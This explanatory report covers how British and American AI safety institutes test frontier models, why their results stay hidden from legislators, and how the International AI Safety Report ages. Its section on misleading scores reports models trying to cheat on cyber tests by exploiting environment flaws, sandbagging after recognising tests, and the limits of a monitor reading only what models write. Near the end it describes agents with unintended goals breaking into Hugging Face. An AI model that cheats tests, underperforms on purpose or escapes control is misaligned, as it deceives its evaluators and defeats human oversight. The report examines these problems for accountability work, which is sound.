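CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and each additional 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. To measure how far a model lags behind American ones, CAISI finds the American model with a similar score and compares their release dates. For DeepSeek V4, that model was GPT-5.

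These are the combined scores, with five of the nine benchmarks behind them.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Moving programs to another language (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
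| School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. An official who looked only at the science and mathematics scores would see almost no difference between the two models.

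DeepSeek's own figures put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's evaluations differ mainly in their choice of benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its set in advance, so it could not drop tests whose results it disliked. Two of the three tests on which V4 lagged most use non-public questions, so memorization may have raised its scores on other tests. But those two tests are also harder and leave more room for a better model to pull ahead, and the scores fit either explanation.

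The gap also depends on the skill. In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model about six months older, but similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. AISI used different tasks and also found GLM-5.2's narrow cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. The two institutes built their tests separately, so their agreement is good evidence for the cyber result. According to CAISI, its assessment became public on July 17, a month after the model did.

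### How results travel inside government

The UK technology secretary's department runs AISI, so ministers there don't have to wait for it to publish its findings. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes how these findings inform daily work with AI companies, national security partners and other governments. The National Cyber Security Centre works closely with AISI and turns some of its findings into advice for businesses. Parliament mostly learns of the results secondhand, as when Baroness Lloyd cited AISI's findings to the House of Lords in January 2026.

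In the United States, much of the relevant expertise lies outside the Commerce Department, so CAISI chairs a group called the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024. The first members included the National Security Agency and other parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members contribute specialists and equipment, develop tests together and assess risks jointly. Government nuclear and biological specialists can therefore help design tests as well as interpret the results. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during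 procurement.

The two institutes exchange results, and their April 2024 agreement covers joint testing, shared access to models and transfers of expert staff. The Kimi K3 assessment is a recent product of their cooperation.

AISI hires much of its expertise directly, while CAISI can borrow experts from the taskforce's members. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. It also leads the Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million with its partners by February 2026, but that money pays for outside research on keeping AI systems under control.

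The computing for a test is fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that a long attempt at one task cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five attempts at each of the 96 tasks in AISI's cyber suite would cost about $4,800 per model. Specialist labor is harder to obtain. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks used in its time-horizon estimates, and it once spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around a single model. Those improvements raised the model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points, so an institute with fewer engineers would have reported a lower rate.

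### Where the scores can mislead

A score can be too high because the model cheated. AISI found that every model it checked tried to break the rules of its cyber tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test environment. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. A model that finds a task's hidden text this way may get credit for a skill it never used. Some of the runs in which a model tried to cheat may have failed anyway, so subtracting these percentages from the scores would not reliably correct them. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate records what a model achieved but not how. Finding out how requires reading long records of the model's work.

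A score can also be too low because the model recognized the test and held back, which testers call sandbagging. AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The monitor reads only what a model writes, so it could miss one that held back without writing down its reasons. AISI has confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to, even ones several generations old. In April 2026 it placed an agent in a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out AISI's name and identified one of its staff. Recognizing a test doesn't help a model fake a 32-step attack, so this problem casts much more doubt on failures than on successes.

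The largest known error comes from stopping tests too early. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and testers cap the number per attempt to limit cost and keep results comparable. AISI's time horizons use a cap of 2.5 million tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap to 50 million lifted the best models' horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60 percent steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. CAISI capped the agent tasks in its DeepSeek V4 evaluation at 1 million tokens, using its own weighted count. If the same pattern holds there, the evaluation may have understated both the best American models' abilities and their lead. Officials can ask whether a score was still rising when the test stopped, which would make it a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

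### Whether the institutes would notice a slowdown

The institutes' tests can show a lack of progress, to some extent. AISI gives successive models the same tasks under the same cap and plots the best score so far, so a year without progress would appear as a flat line. The institutes also publish unimpressive results. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model it had tested earlier. AISI found that every model's score on a set of health questions levelled off within its usual token budget. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set, although the averages rose.

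But a flat line could also mean that the test is saturated. The longest task in AISI's time-horizon suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the low cap, so someone who saw only the chart might mistake the limit of the test for a plateau in AI. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI is building harder ranges with active defenders, which will show more about what the newest models can do, but it will also need to run older models on the new ranges before it can extend the trend.

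A slowdown in AI progress could go unnoticed in subjects the institutes don't test. The institutes concentrate on security risks, and their longest series of results cover hacking and programming, where a computer can check the model's work and the model can learn from its mistakes during the attempt. AISI suspects that extra computing helps less where feedback is weak or slow. Models could stop improving at legal advice or running a project while their cyber results kept doubling every few months.

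## What secrecy keeps from lawmakers

Legislators may never see the results of a government institute's tests, however good the tests are. CAISI, for example, has published only a few of its evaluations. Governments and companies withhold results for several reasons, and legislators can overcome some kinds of secrecy much more easily than others.

### Four kinds of secrecy

| Kind | Who decides | Who still sees the results | Whom it shuts out |
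|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial confidentiality | The developer and the testing agency, in their agreement | The testers and that developer | Legislators, rival developers, outside researchers |
| Withholding hazardous detail | The testers | Government specialists and the developer | Anyone who might copy a dangerous method, though legislators still get the conclusion |
| Classification | Executive officials, under national security rules | People with a clearance and a reason to know | The public, most legislative aides, company staff without a clearance |
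| Executive control of staff | Ministers or the president's appointees | Whomever they choose | Everyone else, often including legislators |

Early access requires commercial confidentiality, because a developer that hands over an unreleased model also hands over information its rivals would like to have. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreements that first gave NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

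Legislators lose little by not seeing hazardous details. For example, AISI keeps its biology and chemistry questions private, but a member of Parliament doesn't need to read them to act on the finding that models outscore experts.

Classification is a legal status that officials give to information whose release could damage national security. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that a company's own developers may not learn how their model scored on a classified test if they have no clearance.

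A government can restrict information without giving it any special legal status, by telling its staff not to publish it or by taking down what they have published. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department took down its announcement of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters reporter Rozen found the announcement missing from the department's website six days after it appeared.

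### Who in a legislature may see classified material

Members of the US Congress can see classified information without a security clearance because of the office they hold. House members must first swear not to disclose it, and the executive branch still largely decides what to show members of either chamber. Their aides need both a clearance and a reason to know the material, and usually only a few people in a member's personal office qualify. The aide who writes a member's memos on AI may therefore be unable to attend classified briefings on it.

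Lawmakers' access to classified results also depends on their committee. Intelligence agencies regularly brief the intelligence committees of both chambers. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, and therefore CAISI, but has no comparable routine for classified briefings. The members who write the law on AI testing can therefore have less access to classified results than their colleagues on the intelligence committees.

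The US Constitution protects lawmakers from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him. But each chamber can discipline its members for revealing secrets. The Senate Intelligence Committee can also vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. In practice, most members can say after a classified briefing that they are worried, but they can't explain why.

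In Britain, ministers see the secret material their work requires, but ordinary MPs have no right to it. Parliament leaves most oversight of intelligence work to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister nominates its members from both Houses and can remove sensitive passages from its reports. The Official Secrets Act binds the members for life. The committee oversees the agency that runs the National Cyber Security Centre, but AISI is part of a regular government department, which answers to an ordinary select committee.

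### The June order and the halt to publication

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Congress doesn't vote on executive orders. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The order called for a classified benchmarking process to measure what AI models can do in cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It does not define the term further. It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model crosses the threshold and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days. That period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and not at public release,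 as many news reports said. The public might wait longer. The order also bars reading this section as authority for compulsory licensing.

The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, who must consult other officials. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, read this as letting the director decide when to share assessments. Hickok read it as letting the director decide which models cross the threshold. Hickok's reading fits the wording better, because the previous sentence uses "determine" only for the threshold. Neither reading gives Congress a role, and the order does not require anyone to report results to it.

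A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and their instruction followed growing concern that criminals could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing for the government. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but a White House spokeswoman did not deny the story and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

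Despite the halt, CAISI published two assessments in July. One covered GLM-5.2 and came out nine days after CAISI finished it. The other, done jointly with AISI, covered Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so a US senator who wanted a government's public findings on a new American model had to look to Britain, where AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra in September.

The government also acted on evidence it did not publish. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide. Five Democratic senators later wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which was afterwards described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

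On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, compared with up to $10 million for 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed $100 million instead but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. CAISI's unpublished results would have given the committee a better idea of what the agency's work was worth.

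The next day, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that foreign adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, but he asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". His reasons were mostly commercial. CAISI's reports had shown businesses which Chinese models had security flaws, and American researchers could build on its findings. Budd's request carries some weight because he belongs to the president's party and was not asking for more regulation.

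### Letters, a lawsuit and a new reporting line

By early August the administration had finished the voluntary framework, and on August 4 White House staff went over it with companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those present. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, which left out legislators, researchers and allied governments.

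The framework was not classified. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, opened a lawsuit with its *Complaint* (2026). The *Complaint* quotes an unnamed White House official telling reporters that this lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House therefore withheld the framework through executive control, not classification.

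Some details came out anyway. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It also calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses each model during the review. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that some companies at the meeting felt they had received little guidance, so a legislator who saw the text might not learn much from it. Congress would still want to know that the criteria are vague, so this is a weak reason to withhold the text.

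On August 3, Senators Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly wrote to six senior officials to ask how the administration decides that a model is a security risk, which agencies decide it, and whether outside experts can take part in the benchmarking. The letter asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). He may have asked by letter because the administration had not briefed his committee on these points, or because he knew some of the answers and wanted a version he could use in public.

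Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13 to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. He requested a reply by September 1. He also raised concerns that CAISI had reportedly not checked for censorship and Communist Party talking points in its latest published evaluations of Chinese models, although the president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to do so.

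All of these writers except Budd belonged to the minority party. Any member can send a letter, but only a committee can legally demand documents by subpoena, and the majority controls the committees. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, after both deadlines had passed.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which may withhold some kinds, including classified material and trade secrets. On August 7, Protect Democracy used the Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, its participants' names and its legal authority, but not the classified benchmarks. The group received no documents and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists a supporting declaration from Josh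 Becker, a California state senator. State legislators also pass AI laws, but they have no power to hold federal agencies accountable.

One of the group's arguments concerned an upcoming vote in Congress. In July the White House had launched GOLD EAGLE, a program through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. A 2015 law that legally protects companies sharing such information was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress had to decide whether to renew the protection for a program whose participants and terms the administration had not made public.

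On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 27 other groups urged Trump to release the framework. The groups, which ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, accepted that some portions might have to stay secret but argued that Congress needed the rest to legislate. That month the administration also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the lawsuit. But the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

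Over the same months CAISI lost two directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

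In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, before the June order. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

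Critics fear that political appointees could now soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. The president's staff may learn about a dangerous model sooner than before, while Congress is told less.

### Britain moved in the opposite direction

Britain began with more secrecy, and AISI shared few results with ordinary MPs before its December 2025 report. AISI is now the more open of the two institutes, but it still releases some findings late. In July 2026 it published what it called its "first public analysis" of the gap in cyber skills between open-weight and closed models (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The analysis drew partly on internal tests from 2025, so legislators who debated open-weight models in the first half of 2026 lacked figures that the government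 already had.

AISI also has a stronger position in its government than CAISI does. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to ABC News, and Transformer calls it the British government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI. But ministers run the department that houses AISI and could presumably make it more secretive again. AISI's staff are civil servants, who by convention speak for their ministers when they give evidence to a parliamentary committee. MPs have better information than members of Congress mainly because British ministers currently let AISI publish.

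### Reasons for secrecy and what it costs

There is good reason to keep test tasks secret, because a hacking benchmark contains working attacks that people could misuse. Hickok, who opposes the June order, accepts that classifying a benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works.

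Misuse is a weaker reason for hiding scores. Reading that Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack on a company network doesn't teach anyone how to carry one out. A ranking might tell a criminal which model to try, and the risk is greatest for open-weight models. Yet those were the models CAISI still published results on in July. Secrecy would achieve less there because criminals can test the models themselves, but the pattern doesn't suggest that fear of misuse was the only motive.

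The other main argument for secrecy is that publishing results could discourage cooperation. American developers submit their models voluntarily, and a company that expected the government to publish an embarrassing result might keep its next model to itself. The evidence for this is thin. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May, while CAISI was still publishing, although its reports had mostly embarrassed Chinese companies. Secrecy can also discourage cooperation, because companies that had not heard the details in August might stay out of reviews they knew too little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

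Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying that the framework is still changing. They could address that by dating each version.

The main problem with secrecy is that nobody outside can find mistakes in the tests. AISI published its findings, so outsiders know that its token cap had led it to underestimate models' cyber skills. If the American benchmark's tests stop too early, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold without any independent expert noticing. Hickok notes that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. By contrast, the government approves drugs and tests cars under published criteria and keeps records that outside experts can eventually review.

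Secrecy also makes lawmakers depend on the companies they oversee for information. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but neither gave as much information as the members requested, according to Casar's office (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Members who doubted the answers had no recent CAISI report on either company's models to check them against.

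Legislators who think AI has stalled lose the most, because tests of unreleased models provide some of the strongest evidence against that view.

### Courses between secrecy and full publication

Publishing results late would give a developer time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it, but the results would go out of date because AI is improving quickly. At the pace AISI estimated in May, the time horizon on cyber tasks grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so a legislator who reads a result six months after the test should assume that the best models can now handle much longer tasks. A delay of a few weeks would do much less harm, and CAISI has shown that it can publish within nine days.

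AISI's December 2025 report combined the results of several models, which protects individual companies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives another example from the joint assessment, in which leading American models together achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. Such figures are enough to show whether AI is still improving, but a legislator can't tell from them which company to question. Rivals can often guess whose model did best because there are so few leading developers.

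In closed committee sessions, members can hear names, recent results and some hazardous detail, and they can ask questions. But the executive branch chooses what to present, most aides can't attend, and members can't repeat what they heard to persuade colleagues or voters. The five senators' idea of an unclassified answer with a classified annex would partly solve this, because members could quote the main text in debate and check it against the annex.

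A published list of tests would reveal the least, because it would contain no scores or methods. It could name each model and give the date of the test, the kinds of risk the testers examined, and whether the safeguards were on. It would take little work to compile. With such a list, a member of the Science Committee could have seen which of CAISI's evaluations remained unpublished and asked for a particular one. A sudden lack of new entries would also show that testing had stopped. To protect a company's plans, an entry could wait until the company releases the model. Companies never release some models, so the list would also need a deadline for publishing entries regardless of release.

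## The International AI Safety Report and its updates

Lawmakers who can't see a government's unpublished test results can still read the International AI Safety Report, which is free, requires no clearance, and gathers research from many countries into one document. But the report relies on published evidence, so it leaves out anything that CAISI or a company withholds, and its evidence is months old by the time it comes out.

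### How the writers produce it

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on February 3, 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition under Bengio's leadership, and together they had full discretion over its content. AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat. Outside specialists read early drafts. The combined draft then went to a group of senior advisers, reviewers from civil society and industry, and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organizations. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft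 and OpenAI.

The writers weigh the comments and use those they find appropriate. The panel gives only technical feedback, so a government can object to a sentence but can't remove it. Governments have more power over the UN climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line. Under the rules Britain published in *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers should seek consensus and explain where and why experts disagree, and they may note dissenting views.

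For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used scientific, technical and economic evidence published before December 2025, including academic papers, benchmark data from groups such as Epoch AI, and companies' documentation of their own models. The evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, for example, is solid, but for risks from future systems they had to rely on modeling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

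The report contains no policy recommendations, which lets governments that disagree about regulation support the same document. Readers don't always notice this. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, published by the sustainable development think tank IISD, treats the report's statement that several layers of protection work better than one as a recommendation. This is understandable, since a finding about which safeguards work best is close to advice.

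The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is 220 pages long and cites 1,451 references, far more than a minister will read, so it includes shorter versions. A one-page list of developments since the last edition comes first, followed by a three-page executive summary, and each section opens with a box of key points. The short versions lose some detail. According to the one-page list, AI agents can "reliably complete" some programming tasks of about half an hour. Readers learn only much later that this means succeeding 80 percent of the time, which the writers think is probably too low for many professional uses. The cut-off date for evidence is in the introduction, so someone who stops at the executive summary won't see it.

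### What the editions found about capability

In his foreword to the first Key Update, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. That update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025 and covered capabilities. The second, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), appeared a month later and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

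The table below compares the capability findings. Its first column gives the state of AI shortly before the January 2025 edition, as the writers later described it.

| | Late 2024 | Key Update, October 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Inconsistent results on olympiad problems | Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with five of six problems solved | Gold-medal level, but unable to solve problems that need novel insight |
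| Coding | About 40% of the real-world problems in SWE-bench Verified | Over 60% | Able to write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks |
| Task length at 50% success | 18 minutes | Over 2 hours | Just over 2 hours |
| Uneven performance | Agents managed only small tasks in limited demonstrations | Low success rates on realistic workplace tasks | Failures at counting objects, reasoning about space and recovering from basic errors |

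On task length, the February edition added almost nothing to the October update.

The International AI Safety Report calls AI's performance "jagged", because a model can do very well on a hard task and then fail an easier one. A pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task. Models in one study correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday American culture but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopian culture. The October update described reasoning models whose scores fell by as much as 65 percent when researchers rephrased the test questions. Some studies of programmers found that AI made them 20 to 30 percent faster at certain tasks, while another found that it slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent. A politician who has seen a chatbot fail at something simple will find similar cases in the report and its updates, along with evidence that models were improving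 quickly at other things.

For the years to 2030, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, worked with the writers on four scenarios:

- **Progress stalls.** AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant that can carry out longer tasks on a computer but can't readily learn new skills.
- **Progress continues.** AI completes many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month.
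- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and found little agreement among experts about which is most likely. They cite a pilot study that estimated the chance of one kind of acceleration, in which AI packs six years' worth of progress into two. The median AI forecaster put it at 20 percent, while skilled general forecasters put it at 8 percent.

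### How one claim aged

In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the most capable systems succeeded half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours. This matches GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR added GPT-5 on August 6, 2025, according to the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the figure was almost four months old at the report's cut-off and older still by publication. METR had posted a result for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on November 19, early enough for the report to include it.

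The report covers evidence gathered through the end of November and was published two months later. METR added results for Claude Opus 4.5 during those two months and for GPT-5.2 the day after publication.

A simple calculation shows roughly what the best models could do on publication day. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then *m* months after GPT-5's result it should be

2.28 hours × 2^(*m*/*d*).

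Publication came six months after GPT-5's result. The formula gives about 4 hours with the seven-month doubling time that Bengio and colleagues use. It gives about 6.5 hours with the four-month doubling time that MIT Technology Review reported for METR's chart, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). The published figure was therefore probably between a third and a little over half of the true one.

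By autumn the difference was far larger. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Date | Event | Months since GPT-5's result | Longest tasks for the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 6, 2025 | METR logs GPT-5's result | 0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 30, 2025 | Last day for evidence | 3.8 | Not estimated |
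| February 3, 2026 | The second edition comes out | 5.9 | About 4 to 6.5 hours (estimate) |
| November 20, 2026 | METR updates its chart | 15.5 | About 40 hours |

A legislator who opened the report on November 20 would have found a figure 15.5 months old. By then, the best models could handle tasks about 17 times as long. Adjusting for the figure's age would have closed only part of the gap, because the report's rate of progress was also out of date. Extrapolating with its doubling time of seven months gives about 11 hours for November 2026, about a quarter of what METR found.

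The comparison is rough because METR had switched to a new set of tasks. It had warned in May that its old ones could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, also describes capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

The February edition's mathematics forecast is just as badly out of date. Experts had forecast a 50 percent chance that models would solve 55 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a tiered set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. In 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest tier, and had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. That overtook the February edition's statement that, in the view of most experts, AI could not solve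 mathematics problems that require novel insight.

The report's warnings about open-ended work have held up better. In its November update, METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reported that they did worse than people. Similarly, no model met the standard for an employee in Hong's trials on Epoch AI's own work. An official still using the February edition late in 2026 should therefore distrust its numbers for mathematics and programming most, since no Key Update seems to have replaced them by then.

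### Which governments back it, and who uses it

Governments back the report mainly by nominating someone to its panel, which doesn't commit them to its findings. The October 2025 update listed 30 countries on the panel, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio and colleagues listed 29 countries in the second edition, including China, India, France, Germany, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The United States, which signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit, is missing from that list without explanation. American scientists from MIT, Stanford and Berkeley still contributed, and the large American AI companies reviewed drafts. A member of Congress can therefore cite the report as partly the work of American experts, but not as a document the US government supports.

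The report's clearest uses are at international meetings. Peter Kyle cited the first edition at a conference in Munich. The second edition came out 13 days before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, where Britain planned to showcase it, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to it.

Some governments also pass the findings on to their own officials. Australia's industry department summarizes the report on its website, names the Australian on the panel and repeats the range of possibilities for 2030. It last updated the page on June 1, 2026, half a year after the report's cut-off for evidence. Someone who reads only that page learns that AI has continued to improve, but not by how much. None of these uses shows that the report changed a bill.

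### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 experts from all five UN regions, and Bengio is one of its co-chairs. Its mandate is broader than the one from Bletchley because every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on July 1, 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. AI's capabilities and likely course are one of the report's seven subjects, which also include the economy, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with capabilities. The panel published the executive summary in all six official UN languages and the full text in English and French. Its next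 annual report is due in time for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

A yearly schedule would cause the panel the same problem with delay that Bengio's team has had, but the panel also publishes short briefs on urgent matters. The first concerned a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026. The panel released the brief unedited on September 21, within about three months of the incident, so that world leaders gathering in New York could read it.

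According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the agents had a goal their makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. The panel concluded that stopping them did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. An aide comparing the two might think the experts had reversed themselves in seven months.

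Different definitions partly explain the difference. In February, "loss of control" meant that AI systems were operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel's definition is less demanding and applies when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face incident was new evidence, but it didn't meet the February definition because people stopped the agents.

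Agreement between these two expert bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones, because Bengio has a leading role in both and both draw on much of the same published research.

### Criticisms and replies

The delay comes partly from the need for consensus, since collecting comments from 29 countries and dozens of organizations takes time. But review can't be the only cause, because people who work alone and publish quickly also fall behind. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher looked back at forecasts for 2026 made on January 14. About a month later, those for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". The report's writers could easily make the delay visible by printing the date of each measurement next to the number, so that readers could see when a figure published in February was measured in August.

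The report's caution in not giving odds for its four scenarios is harder to defend. It lets ministers pick the scenario they already favour, whether that is AI reaching a plateau by 2030 or outperforming people. One possible reply is that nobody knows which scenario is right and that invented odds would mislead. The report also states plainly that capabilities have improved and that most experts expect them to keep improving, so the plateau scenario does not support the belief that AI has already stopped advancing.

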